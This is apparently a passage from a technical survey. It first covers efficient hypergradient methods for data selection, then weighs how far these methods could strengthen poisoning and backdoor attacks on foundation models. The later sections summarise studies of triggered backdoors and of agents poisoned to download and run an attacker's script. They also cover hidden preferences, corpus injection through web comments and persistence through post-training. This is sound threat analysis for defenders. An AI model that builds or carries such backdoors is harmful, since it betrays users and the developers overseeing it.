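REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues use, computes the exact hypergradient from a small number of saved states. Training must be deterministic, with the data order, augmentation and every other random choice fixed, so that rerunning it from a saved state always reproduces the same later states. The program can then delete a state and recompute it from an earlier one when the backward pass reaches it.

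The backward pass needs the states in order from last to first. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments, divides each segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 steps, it works like this:

1. Train from the start, saving the state at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000.
2. Go back to step 9,000 and train again, saving every hundredth state up to 9,900.
3. Go back to step 9,900 and save every tenth state up to 9,990.
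4. Go back to step 9,990 and save every state from there on. Backpropagate through these ten steps and delete their states.
5. Go back to step 9,980, rebuild the next ten states, and continue in the same way to the start of training, rebuilding the larger segments when needed.

The saved states form a tree in which each one branches into $k$ later ones, and only the branches in use take up space. For $T$ steps the tree has $\log_k T$ levels, four in this case. REPLAY stores at most $k$ states per level, so about $k \log_k T = 40$ states, or 480 GB, which fits on a disk. Each level replays roughly one full run in total, and Engstrom and colleagues put the cost at $1 + \log_k T = 5$ training runs. (A direct count for this example gives about 36,000 steps, so five runs is slightly generous.)

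| Segments per level, $k$ | States stored | Storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 320 GB | 14 |
| 10 | 40 | 480 GB | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.4 TB | 3 |
| No replay, every state saved | 10,000 | 120 TB | 1 |

Very small values of $k$ require too much extra training for the storage they save. Reducing $k$ from 10 to 2 saves a third of the storage but almost triples the amount of training. The general technique, rematerialization, is decades old and is also used in compilers, but Engstrom and colleagues believe they were the first to apply this version of it to hypergradients.

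The figures above don't include the backward pass through the training run. Each training step already contains a backward pass, so differentiating through the step means running a backward pass over a backward pass. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. An ordinary backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so differentiating through the whole run adds the equivalent of 1.3 to 2 training runs. With $k = 10$, one hypergradient then takes as much compute as six or seven training runs.

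In practice the ratio is worse, because their implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large models usually train in faster 16-bit formats. Specialized software such as FlashAttention also speeds up ordinary training, but it had no counterpart for this operation. The computation is also wasted if training is far from metasmooth, since the exact hypergradient may then be infinite.

### Choosing data and learning rates with exact hypergradients

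Engstrom and colleagues report their largest gain on DataComp-small, the smallest of the data-selection competition's four scales. Entrants choose from a pool of 12.8 million captioned images. The organizers then use a fixed procedure to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the chosen images, and score the entry by the model's average over 38 tests.

The outer variable is the number of copies of each example, which has no derivative because it is a whole number. Engstrom and colleagues therefore train with the current counts but give every example in the pool an additional weight $z_i$, equal to zero, at one late step $s$. For plain gradient descent, the hypergradient with respect to this weight is

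$$\frac{dF}{dz_i} = -\eta\, A_{s+1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w_s)$$

This is Ren and colleagues' one-step rule, except that $A_{s+1}$, the effect of a change at that step on the final score, replaces the current gradient on trusted data. The algorithm adds a copy of the example if the result is negative and removes one if it is positive. Each update covers an eighth of the pool, and then training starts again.

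The trick also greatly reduces the computation. Because $z$ acts only at step $s$, the backward pass can stop there. In the CLIP experiment, $s$ was 2,800 and training had 3,125 steps, so the backward pass had to cover only the last 325. Some exactness is lost because the derivative is exact only for a tiny weight at one late step, but the algorithm uses it to estimate the effect of adding an example to the whole run.

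The method still beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry beat randomly chosen data, and it took the lead after only a few updates. Engstrom and colleagues used only about 80% of the pool, because many of the web links no longer worked. However, where they could, they computed $F$ on examples from the same sources as the tests, including the ImageNet training set. They kept these examples separate from the test sets, so the result is legitimate, but a curator who doesn't know what the final tests will look like should expect a smaller gain.

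The gains were smaller for Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google. Engstrom and colleagues selected examples from four public collections for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They introduced the extra weights 150 steps before the end of training.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
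|---|---|---|
| All 270,679 examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS, an earlier gradient-based method | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen with hypergradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The BBH test has only 920 questions, so the gain of 1.5 points is about 14 questions, roughly one standard error. MMLU has 18,721 questions, which makes its gain more convincing. The target sets that defined $F$ had only 23 examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU. As the updates continued, the loss on these examples fell further below the loss on separate validation examples. Engstrom and colleagues limited this overfitting by using only part of the target set for each update and by using the validation loss to help pick the best iteration.

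A learning rate acts at every step, so the backward pass in the schedule experiment had to cover the whole run. That was feasible because the model was a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Fifty hypergradient steps were compared with a grid search of over 1,000 runs (an appendix gives 528, but the values it lists make 1,188 combinations). The difference in compute is smaller than these counts suggest. If a hypergradient takes as much compute as six training runs, 50 of them take as much as 300 runs, though saving every state, which is possible with a small network, would roughly halve that.

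### Cheaper second derivatives

Memory is also a problem within each step. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, found that standard software wastes a lot of it. The backward pass has to multiply the row vector $A_{t+1}$ by the Hessian $H_t$. An automatic differentiation library normally does this with a second backward pass through the first one, and to do so it stores the first pass's intermediate results. But the Hessian is symmetric, so

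$$A_{t+1} H_t = \big(H_t A_{t+1}^\top\big)^\top$$

A library can use forward mode to compute the Hessian-vector product on the right together with the gradient, without storing the intermediate results of the inner backward pass.

Their method, MixFlow-MG, rearranges the training program so that the library does this. It requires changing only a few lines of code and gives the same hypergradient. In a representative test, it reduced active memory by up to 95% and running time by 25%. Kemaev and colleagues found the wasteful form in every open-source implementation that they checked, and found that compilers do not fix the problem automatically.

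Without checkpoints, MixFlow-MG's memory use grows with the number of steps in the window, so long runs still need a lot of memory. Kemaev and colleagues designed the method for truncated unrolling. MixFlow-MG reduces the resources each step needs and REPLAY reduces the number of stored states, so an engineer could in principle combine them.

### DataRater

The same group at Google DeepMind used MixFlow-MG to build a filter for pretraining data, which Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) describe in *DataRater*. The filter is a network with 50 million parameters that reads a piece of text $x_i$ and returns a score $\phi(x_i)$. Within each batch, the scores become weights that add up to one:

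$$a_i = \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}}$$

The outer variables are the filter's parameters rather than a separate weight for each training document, so the filter can rate documents it was not trained on.

To train the filter, Calian and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter language model for two steps on batches weighted by the filter. They measured the model's loss on held-out text from the same dataset and backpropagated through both steps to the filter. They used eight such models at once, averaged the resulting filter updates, and periodically restarted the models so that they covered different stages of training. MetaPoison staggers its proxy models for the same reason. They then discarded the lowest-scoring part of each batch and trained new models on the rest.

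For a model with a billion parameters, filtering reduced the compute needed to match ordinary training by up to 46.6%, after counting the compute used to score the text. Training the filter takes another 58.4% of the compute for one ordinary run, so even in the best case, filtering saves compute overall only if the filter is used for at least two runs. Calian and colleagues argue that the compute spent on training the filter can be spread over many later models, some of them much larger.

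The filter brought large gains on the Pile and on an uncleaned version of C4, two collections made up largely of web text. Gains were minor on the standard C4, which is already strictly filtered, and on some tests the model trained on filtered data never caught up with the one trained on unfiltered data. The filter gave low scores to text with broken encodings, scanning errors and irrelevant content. Hand-written rules can also catch some of this, which would explain why the filter helped less on standard C4. The filter carried over well between model sizes, helping models with 50 million to a billion parameters, and the best share of data to discard from each dataset was the same at every size.

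Two steps is a very short horizon, and Wu and colleagues found that tuning a learning rate over short horizons can give badly misleading results. Calian and colleagues also tried one, four and eight steps, and found that two performed very similarly to four and eight. That comparison reveals little about effects that take thousands of steps to appear. But they measured the savings over full training runs, so the filter was useful despite any bias. Recognizing garbled text as bad training data probably doesn't require looking far ahead, whereas a poisoner may need effects that last until the end of training.

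### Ignoring the curvature

Implicit differentiation doesn't need the training history, but inverting the Hessian takes a lot of compute for large models. *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical* (Choe, Mehta et al., 2023) replaces the inverse with the identity matrix. In the one-parameter model, where $H = 4$, this makes every hypergradient four times too large but keeps the signs and proportions right, so a smaller step size corrects the error. With many parameters, the substitution can also change the hypergradient's direction. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the true inverse gives the flat direction 100 times as much weight as the steep one, while the identity matrix weights them equally.

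Their method, SAMA, makes two further changes. Adam rescales the gradient for each parameter, so SAMA multiplies $\nabla_w F$ by a matrix $D$ that describes how the optimizer's step responds to the gradient. $D$ is diagonal, which makes this cheap. SAMA then avoids the mixed derivatives $M$ by shifting the parameters a little in the direction $v = D\,\nabla_w F$ and back:

$$\frac{dF}{dz} \approx -\frac{\nabla_z L(w+\epsilon v, z) - \nabla_z L(w-\epsilon v, z)}{2\epsilon}$$

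This takes three ordinary backward passes, one for $\nabla_w F$ and one for each shifted copy. Because they are ordinary, standard software can split the work efficiently among several GPUs.

Choe and colleagues report that SAMA on four GPUs had up to 4.8 times the throughput and used up to 3.8 times less memory than earlier implicit methods on one GPU. On a single GPU, SAMA had 1.7 times the throughput and used half the memory. Much of the four-GPU gain therefore comes from the extra hardware, though the single-GPU gain is still useful and SAMA is partly meant to make use of more GPUs.

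Reweighting needed the correction for Adam to work well. Choe and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on text with unreliable labels, and used a small clean set to learn how much weight to give each example. On the chemistry dataset ChemProt, accuracy was 57% with ordinary fine-tuning, 61% with reweighting but no correction, and 77% with reweighting and the correction. On Yelp reviews, ordinary fine-tuning reached 84%, reweighting without the correction reached only 81%, and reweighting with it reached 94%.

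They also used SAMA to choose which ImageNet images to discard. Removing 10% or 20% of the dataset slightly raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and the search took a little under half as long as a full training run. They did not test any model with a billion or more parameters because they lacked the hardware.

### Two models in place of a Hessian

Penalty methods turn the bilevel problem into a single optimization over two copies of the model. The proxy $u$ minimizes the training loss alone, while the reference $w$ also takes the validation loss $F$ into account:

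$$\min_{z,\,w}\; F(w) + c\,\Big(L(w,z) - \min_u L(u,z)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets measures how far the reference is from the lowest possible training loss, and the penalty strength $c$ determines how much that matters. When $z_i$ is the weight on example $i$, its derivative is simply

$$c\,\big(\ell_i(w) - \ell_i(u)\big)$$

An example should therefore gain weight if its loss is lower under the model that has also trained on validation data than under the model that hasn't. This comparison doesn't require second derivatives.

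In the one-parameter model, the proxy is at 2.25. With $c = 10$, the reference is at 2.244 and the estimated hypergradient for the weight on the 6 is 0.229, close to the exact 0.234. With $c = 1$, the estimate is 0.189. A stronger penalty makes the estimate more accurate but multiplies a smaller difference between two losses, so noise in either loss causes more error in the estimate.

*ScaleBiO* (2024) applied this approach to language models with about 30 billion parameters. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, its learned data weights beat uniform sampling and two data-selection methods, including LESS, by 1% to 9%. Its convergence guarantee matches the best earlier theory but covers only smooth, strongly convex problems, which excludes training a language model.

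*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to select individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. For each batch, it computes every token's loss under both models and counts only the 60% of tokens for which the reference has the largest advantage towards the training loss. The rest stay in the text as context.

Earlier methods such as RHO-1 score tokens by comparing the model being trained with a fixed reference model. As the model improves, it catches up with the reference, and the scores stop distinguishing useful tokens from useless ones. BLADE instead resets the reference to the current proxy every 1,000 steps and trains it briefly on validation data and selected training data. To save memory, it loads the reference only periodically and computes the scores for many steps in advance.

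Wang, Xiang and their co-authors continued pretraining three models on mathematical web text and used two collections of mathematics problems as the validation set. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests.

| Model | Ordinary training, 5 billion tokens | RHO-1, 3 billion selected | BLADE, 3 billion selected | BLADE's time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.7% | 25.7% | 29.7% | 1.6 |
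| Llama2-7B | 33.8% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 1.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 43.7% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 1.6 |

Ordinary training is a weak baseline here because, unlike both selection methods, it does not use the validation problems. RHO-1 is the fairer comparison, and BLADE's lead over it shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.9 as the models grow. On a test of general abilities, the smallest model averaged 51.9% over three runs with BLADE, 50.7% with RHO-1 and 49.7% with ordinary training.

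Wang and colleagues prove that BLADE converges if it re-evaluates every token at each update. The version they ran processes one batch at a time, and they leave its convergence proof to later work. It also uses a moderate penalty and barely trains the reference, so its scores are rough hypergradients at best. The experiments show that such scores are good enough for filtering text, but not that they are accurate enough for designing a new training example.

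### Larger models, shorter histories

Researchers have also applied two other methods from 2026 to language models. One is LeGo-BiO, which Qiu and colleagues tested on Llama-3.2-1B. It relies on finite differences, so each round of updates requires one training result per outer variable, plus one. It needs 11 results for ten data sources, and would need 270,680 for the 270,679 counts in the Gemma experiment.

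Masiha and colleagues weighted data sources for models as large as Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, so only a small share of its 32 billion parameters changed.

| Method | Largest model | Training steps that one hypergradient covers | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY | Gemma-2B, with LoRA | Last 150 for Gemma, last 325 for CLIP, all 2,000 to 3,000 for a small CIFAR-10 classifier | Several training runs' worth of compute |
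| MixFlow-MG, as used for DataRater | 400 million parameters | 2, with up to 8 in tests | Effects beyond the window |
| SAMA | Under 400 million parameters | None | Curvature |
| *ScaleBiO* | About 30 billion parameters | None | Exactness, since the penalty is finite |
| BLADE | Llama2-13B | None | Exactness, and a proof for the version in use |
| LeGo-BiO | Llama-3.2-1B | None; it compares finished results | Large numbers of outer variables |
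| Masiha and colleagues' variant | Qwen2.5-32B, with LoRA | None | The full hypergradient |

The largest models in the table were all used with methods that do not differentiate through the training history. When the backward pass covered a whole run, the model was a small image classifier. Scaling one kind of hypergradient to billions of parameters therefore doesn't show that another kind will scale. BLADE, for instance, ran on a model with 13 billion parameters, but it could not tune a learning rate, because the learning rate does not appear in the training loss.

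For exact hypergradients, compute is a bigger obstacle than storage. At 30 billion parameters, one Adam state takes 360 GB, and the 40 states that REPLAY needs for a 10,000-step run take 14.4 TB, which a well-equipped laboratory can store. But if each update takes as much compute as six or seven training runs, 50 updates take as much as 300 to 350. That may be feasible for a short fine-tuning run, particularly with LoRA, which also shrinks the states. Almost no one has enough compute to do this for pretraining, unless a smaller proxy or a short window at the end of training gives a good enough answer.

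## What cheaper hypergradients would give an attacker on foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that a developer pretrains on broad data, mostly from the web, and then adapts to many uses. A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, often using direct preference optimization (DPO). Some developers add reinforcement learning. An attacker can try to poison any of these stages.

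Hypergradients made availability poisoning of small image classifiers much stronger, and they are becoming cheaper to compute for larger models. They would make attacks on foundation models more dangerous too if five premises hold:

1. The attacker can afford the computation.
2. Poisons made on a proxy model also work on the real one.
3. The poisons get into the training data and survive filtering.
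4. Their effect survives later training.
5. Optimized poisons achieve something that plain ones do not.

### The attacker's budget

By REPLAY's compute formula, one exact hypergradient through 10,000 training steps takes at least as much compute as three training runs, so 50 hypergradient steps take at least 150 runs. No ordinary attacker could pay for 150 pretraining runs of a leading model. But an attacker can compute the hypergradients on a proxy model instead. If training the proxy takes a thousandth of the compute, the whole attack takes at least 15% of the compute of one pretraining run of the real model.

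Such a proxy is larger than it sounds. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Developers often increase both in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and a thousandth of the compute is enough to train a model with about 1/32 of the parameters. For a victim with 13 billion parameters, the proxy would have about 410 million. The 200 training states that REPLAY would store for it would take up about 1 TB.

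In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 GPUs. At that pace, 150 runs would take about 56 days on the same hardware. A company, a government and some criminals could easily afford this.

The estimate is a lower limit, though, because it leaves out the backward pass through training, the slower 32-bit arithmetic and every failed attempt. If the attacker averaged each hypergradient over 24 proxy runs, to match the number of networks in MetaPoison, the total would rise to 3.6 real runs.

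Attacking fine-tuning takes much less compute. The run is short, and when the victim starts from a public model, the attacker can start from the same one. Researchers who attack this stage still take shortcuts. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons the preference training of models that handle both images and text. It describes backpropagation through the full DPO run as too computationally demanding for modern models of this kind, and instead aligns gradients at a single step, much as *Witches' Brew* does. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) backpropagated through as many as 96 steps, but only for the small GPT-2. For a larger target model, they had enough compute for just one step.

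Hypergradients are harder to use on text than on images because they describe small changes, which an attacker can make to a pixel but not to a word. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats each position in a document as a mixture of all possible tokens, optimizes the mixture, and then rounds it to a single token. In the paper's published example, a fluent children's story becomes partly nonsense.

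Thrush and colleagues avoid this by training a second language model to write the poisons. It paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and its reward for each paraphrase is the hypergradient of the chosen objective with respect to that paraphrase's weight in training, the same quantity a curator computes to reweight data. The resulting paraphrases made GPT-2's weights encode a QR code.

### From the proxy to the real model

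In image classification, poisons often keep much of their effect when the victim's network differs from the proxy. There is less evidence for language models, and the effect of optimized poisons seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

Rosser and colleagues used influence functions to alter 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then repeated the last of ten training epochs. This flipped the prediction to the attacker's label in 547 of 1,800 attempts on the network they had used to compute the changes. The effect carried over weakly between a ResNet and a plain convolutional network, although it was nearly as strong as the original for some pairs of classes. It also weakened when they retrained for more epochs. They conclude that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training.

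The optimizer can matter too. Thrush and colleagues' method worked when they computed hypergradients through Adam but failed when they used plain stochastic gradient descent for this step, even if they later trained the target model on the resulting data with Adam. An attacker could guess that a language-model developer uses Adam, but the data order or the learning-rate schedule would be harder to guess. The QR code is also a pattern in particular weights of a public model, so there is no reason to expect it in a model trained from different initial weights.

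Plain poisons avoid most of this problem because they don't depend on a proxy's gradients. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of document to plant the same backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Even a covert effect can spread between model families without gradients. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer general questions briefly. They removed every answer in which they could detect the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers from Google's Gemma-3 gave it the hidden preference.

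The strength of the effect was hard to predict. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B but 6% on Gemma-4-12B. With Catholicism, it succeeded 12% of the time on Qwen and 38% on Gemma. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and ideas during pretraining, but they have not identified which features of the text transmit the preference. If they are right, an attacker might do better by exploiting these shared associations than by computing a more exact gradient on one proxy model.

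### Getting into the corpus

Graf and colleagues studied a route into pretraining data that is open to almost anyone, the comment sections of other people's websites. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers rely. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for formatting, language and quality. For a random page, the chance that poison reaches the corpus is therefore

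$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300.

Both figures are probably too low. Graf and colleagues swapped poison into existing comments on archived pages instead of posting on real websites, so their estimate leaves out moderation and spam filters. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Also, the poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while the injected comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor.

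Advertising is one route that does not work. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements, because advertising networks load their content after the crawler has saved the page.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, which removes certain kinds of poison almost completely. In a test by Graf and colleagues, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably also damage poisons that depend on exact tokens, like those of Rosser and colleagues. It is less effective against *Phantom Transfer*, which still worked after another model had paraphrased every answer.

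Optimization did little to help the attacker's comments get past data filters. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from public filters, but the revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, so the wording of one short comment may hardly matter.

Filtering also creates a particular problem for hypergradient attacks, because poisons optimized to work together may not work if only about 4% of them get through. The attacker would have to optimize for small random subsets, which would make the optimization harder and the hypergradients noisier.

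### Surviving post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens with four attacks:

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Measurable after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produces gibberish after a trigger | Yes |
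| Context extraction | Repeats the user's private prompt after a trigger | Yes |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers one product or false claim, with no trigger | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests after a trigger | No |

The gibberish attack persisted even with 0.001% of tokens poisoned. The jailbreaking trigger still changed the model's behaviour, but mostly by making its answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, with limited pretraining, were not capable enough to learn the intended pattern. They contrast this with an earlier study by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived safety training, though those backdoors were planted by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

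*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later planted a more dangerous behaviour in language models trained to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught the models to download and run an attacker's script whenever their input contained a trigger. The attacker knew neither the models' architecture nor their post-training recipe. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and it hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks.

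The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the file path made the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produce the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts. The rare string did so for 10.5%. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 8% and 0.35% per attempt. The average rate per attempt must be higher if prompts vary in vulnerability, and even a low rate is serious for an agent that runs all day.

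Results differ on how model size affects poisoning. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, success with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues poisoned a preference between two companies and found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison shifted the preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models, but afterward 7.4 points of that shift remained at 65 million parameters and 2.6 at 1.3 billion.

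The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training data, so those models were trained on more poison but still kept less of its effect. The difference might depend on the kind of behaviour the poison teaches. Ordinary conversations can correct a general preference, but they rarely contain a trigger, so they provide little training signal for unlearning its effect. Neither study included a model as large as the leading ones, so extrapolating either trend is risky.

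An attacker with hypergradients could optimize for persistence directly, by unrolling through a proxy's pretraining and post-training and scoring the model at the end. Rosser and colleagues raise a version based on influence functions and leave it to future work. The attacker would have to guess the post-training data, and the longer unrolling would take more compute and might make the hypergradient less stable.

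Hu and colleagues greatly improved persistence without any of this. Earlier attacks imitated conversations in which the model misbehaves. Their new poisons instead state the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a technical note. For the file path, this raised success on the largest model from 3.2% to 92.7%. The result can support either side of the argument, because it shows that better-designed poison can be much stronger, which leaves room for optimization, but also that a good idea can replace a compute-intensive search.

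### What optimization adds to plain poison

Souly and colleagues provide the main reason to doubt that hypergradients would change much, because their attack worked without any optimization. They pretrained 72 models, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through its data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

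In fine-tuning too, the number of poisons mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisons the attack needed.

Draganov and colleagues found the reverse for their hidden preferences. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so the share of poisoned examples seemed to determine the result. A commenter on their follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, suggests this is because clean data counteracts a preference that affects all of a model's answers, but not behaviour that depends on a trigger absent from that data.

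A toy model with two parameters shows how both results can be true. Let $w$ control the model's general behaviour. Clean examples pull it towards 2, and poisons, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, pull it towards 10. Training with squared error ends at

$$w = 2 + 8\varepsilon$$

which depends only on the share. Let $u$ control what happens after the trigger. It starts at 0, and only poisons affect it, each moving it 1% of the remaining distance to 10. After $n$ poisons,

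$$u = 10\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

which depends only on the count. It reaches 6.3 after 100 poisons and 9.2 after 250, however many clean examples come between them. Real networks don't separate the two so neatly, and Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly weakened during continued clean training.

Optimization can therefore do little to improve a simple backdoor with a rare trigger. Reducing 250 documents to 50 would make the attack easier to carry out, but would hardly justify 150 training runs. Optimization could help more with harder behaviours. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which took about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the command still appeared for 1.4% of prompts. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) learns which set of poisons makes a language-model backdoor stronger.

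Optimization may matter most when the attacker wants to hide the behaviour completely. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to write text that teaches a model a secret answer to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The aim was to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same technique to teach a model bad behaviour that a search of the corpus would not find.

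The attacks in the table have different goals, so the amounts of poison are not a ranking of their efficiency.

| Goal | Amount of poison | Made with gradients? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | No | Worked at all sizes up to 13 billion parameters |
| Malicious command after a file path (Hu and colleagues) | About 500,000 documents | No | 92.7% of prompts, with 32 attempts each |
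| Hidden preference (Draganov and colleagues) | Usually the entire fine-tuning set | No | Worked across most models and targets |
| Secret answer absent from the data (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Under 0.005% of tokens | Yes | Detectable with near certainty |
| One animal's name in place of another (Rosser and colleagues) | 100 documents, or 0.16% of the final stretch of training | Yes | Changed the top prediction at about 0.1% of positions |

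Rosser and colleagues' result comes from a language model with only 8 million parameters. In their image experiments, adding 100 mislabelled copies of the target to the training set worked better than 100 optimized changes, though the optimized changes were much less conspicuous. *Phantom Transfer* achieved concealment with only a prompt and a filter, but it needs a large share of the data. Hypergradients would add something new if they could reduce that share.

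### Damage to overall quality

It is unclear whether the large gains from optimizing availability attacks on image classifiers carry over to pretraining. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that, with random, unoptimized poison, the relative increase in language models' perplexity on clean text follows a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is again the share of poison. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

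A smooth training problem would normally give $a = 2$. In the toy model above, the parameter moves from 2 to $2 + 8\varepsilon$. If the clean loss is $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, it rises by $32\varepsilon^2$, so reducing the share of poison tenfold reduces the damage a hundredfold. The hypergradient with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero at a clean optimum, so a small availability attack does little harm. More harmful poisons increase the coefficient of 32 but leave the exponent at 2.

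Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples can change this. In their solvable regression model, the learner limits the influence of extreme values. A loose limit preserves more of the real signal but gives poisons more influence, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. If extreme values become less common at a rate set by $q$, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are plentiful. With $q = 4$, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

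Small amounts of poison could therefore be more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. But the link from the regression model to language models depends on an assumption about the curvature of the loss that Halder and colleagues support only with numerical evidence. They also used larger shares of poison than most attack studies do. In Engstrom and colleagues' image attack, the attacker controlled 2.5% of the training set, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who edited as much of Wikipedia as possible could poison about 0.27% of one open pretraining corpus. An outsider who wanted to lower a leading model's general quality would need either far more access or a far more efficient attack.

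### Three attackers

The premises are easier to satisfy for some attackers than for others.

| | Outsider who posts on websites | Supplier of fine-tuning or synthetic data | Insider at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over data | A tiny, partly random share of pretraining data | Up to an entire fine-tuning set | Possibly any stage |
| Knowledge of training | Very little | Often the starting model, sometimes the recipe | Potentially the full recipe and saved models |
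| Training to differentiate through | Pretraining of a proxy | A short fine-tuning run | The real recipe, at a smaller scale |
| Options without hypergradients | Backdoors, some changed beliefs | Backdoors and hidden preferences | Changing data, code or weights directly |
| Likely gain from hypergradients | Small | Largest | Mainly better concealment |

The supplier has the most to gain. A short run makes hypergradients feasible to compute, a known starting model makes them more accurate, and the developer has fewer later stages that could remove the effect. The supplier may also decide how to generate the data, which is what Thrush and colleagues optimize. A developer that buys a million synthetic examples because they improve its model may have no reason to suspect that they also serve a second objective.

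An insider could make the best use of hypergradients but may not need them. Someone with access to the training code has simpler ways to change a model, and hundreds of unexplained training runs might attract attention. Poisoned data could still appeal to an insider because the code and weights would pass inspection. Draganov and colleagues warn of "secret loyalties", where a model covertly advances a particular actor's interests. But their experiments give the attacker only the fine-tuning data, so they don't show how much inside knowledge would help.

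For an outside attacker, most of the work is getting text into the training corpus, and hypergradients don't help with that. Poison made without hypergradients already works for simple backdoors, and it doesn't depend on guesses about the victim's training.

### What defenders gain

Defenders have the advantage of being able to differentiate through the real training run. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders can also inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poisons.

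Some defenders already use gradients to screen fine-tuning data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defense for models that summarize text, estimates how much each fine-tuning example affects the loss on 1,000 clean documents and passes the 20% with the largest effects to a second filter. This is practical for a modest fine-tuning set, but a fifth of a pretraining corpus would be far too much to check closely, and the clean documents would probably not contain a backdoor's trigger.

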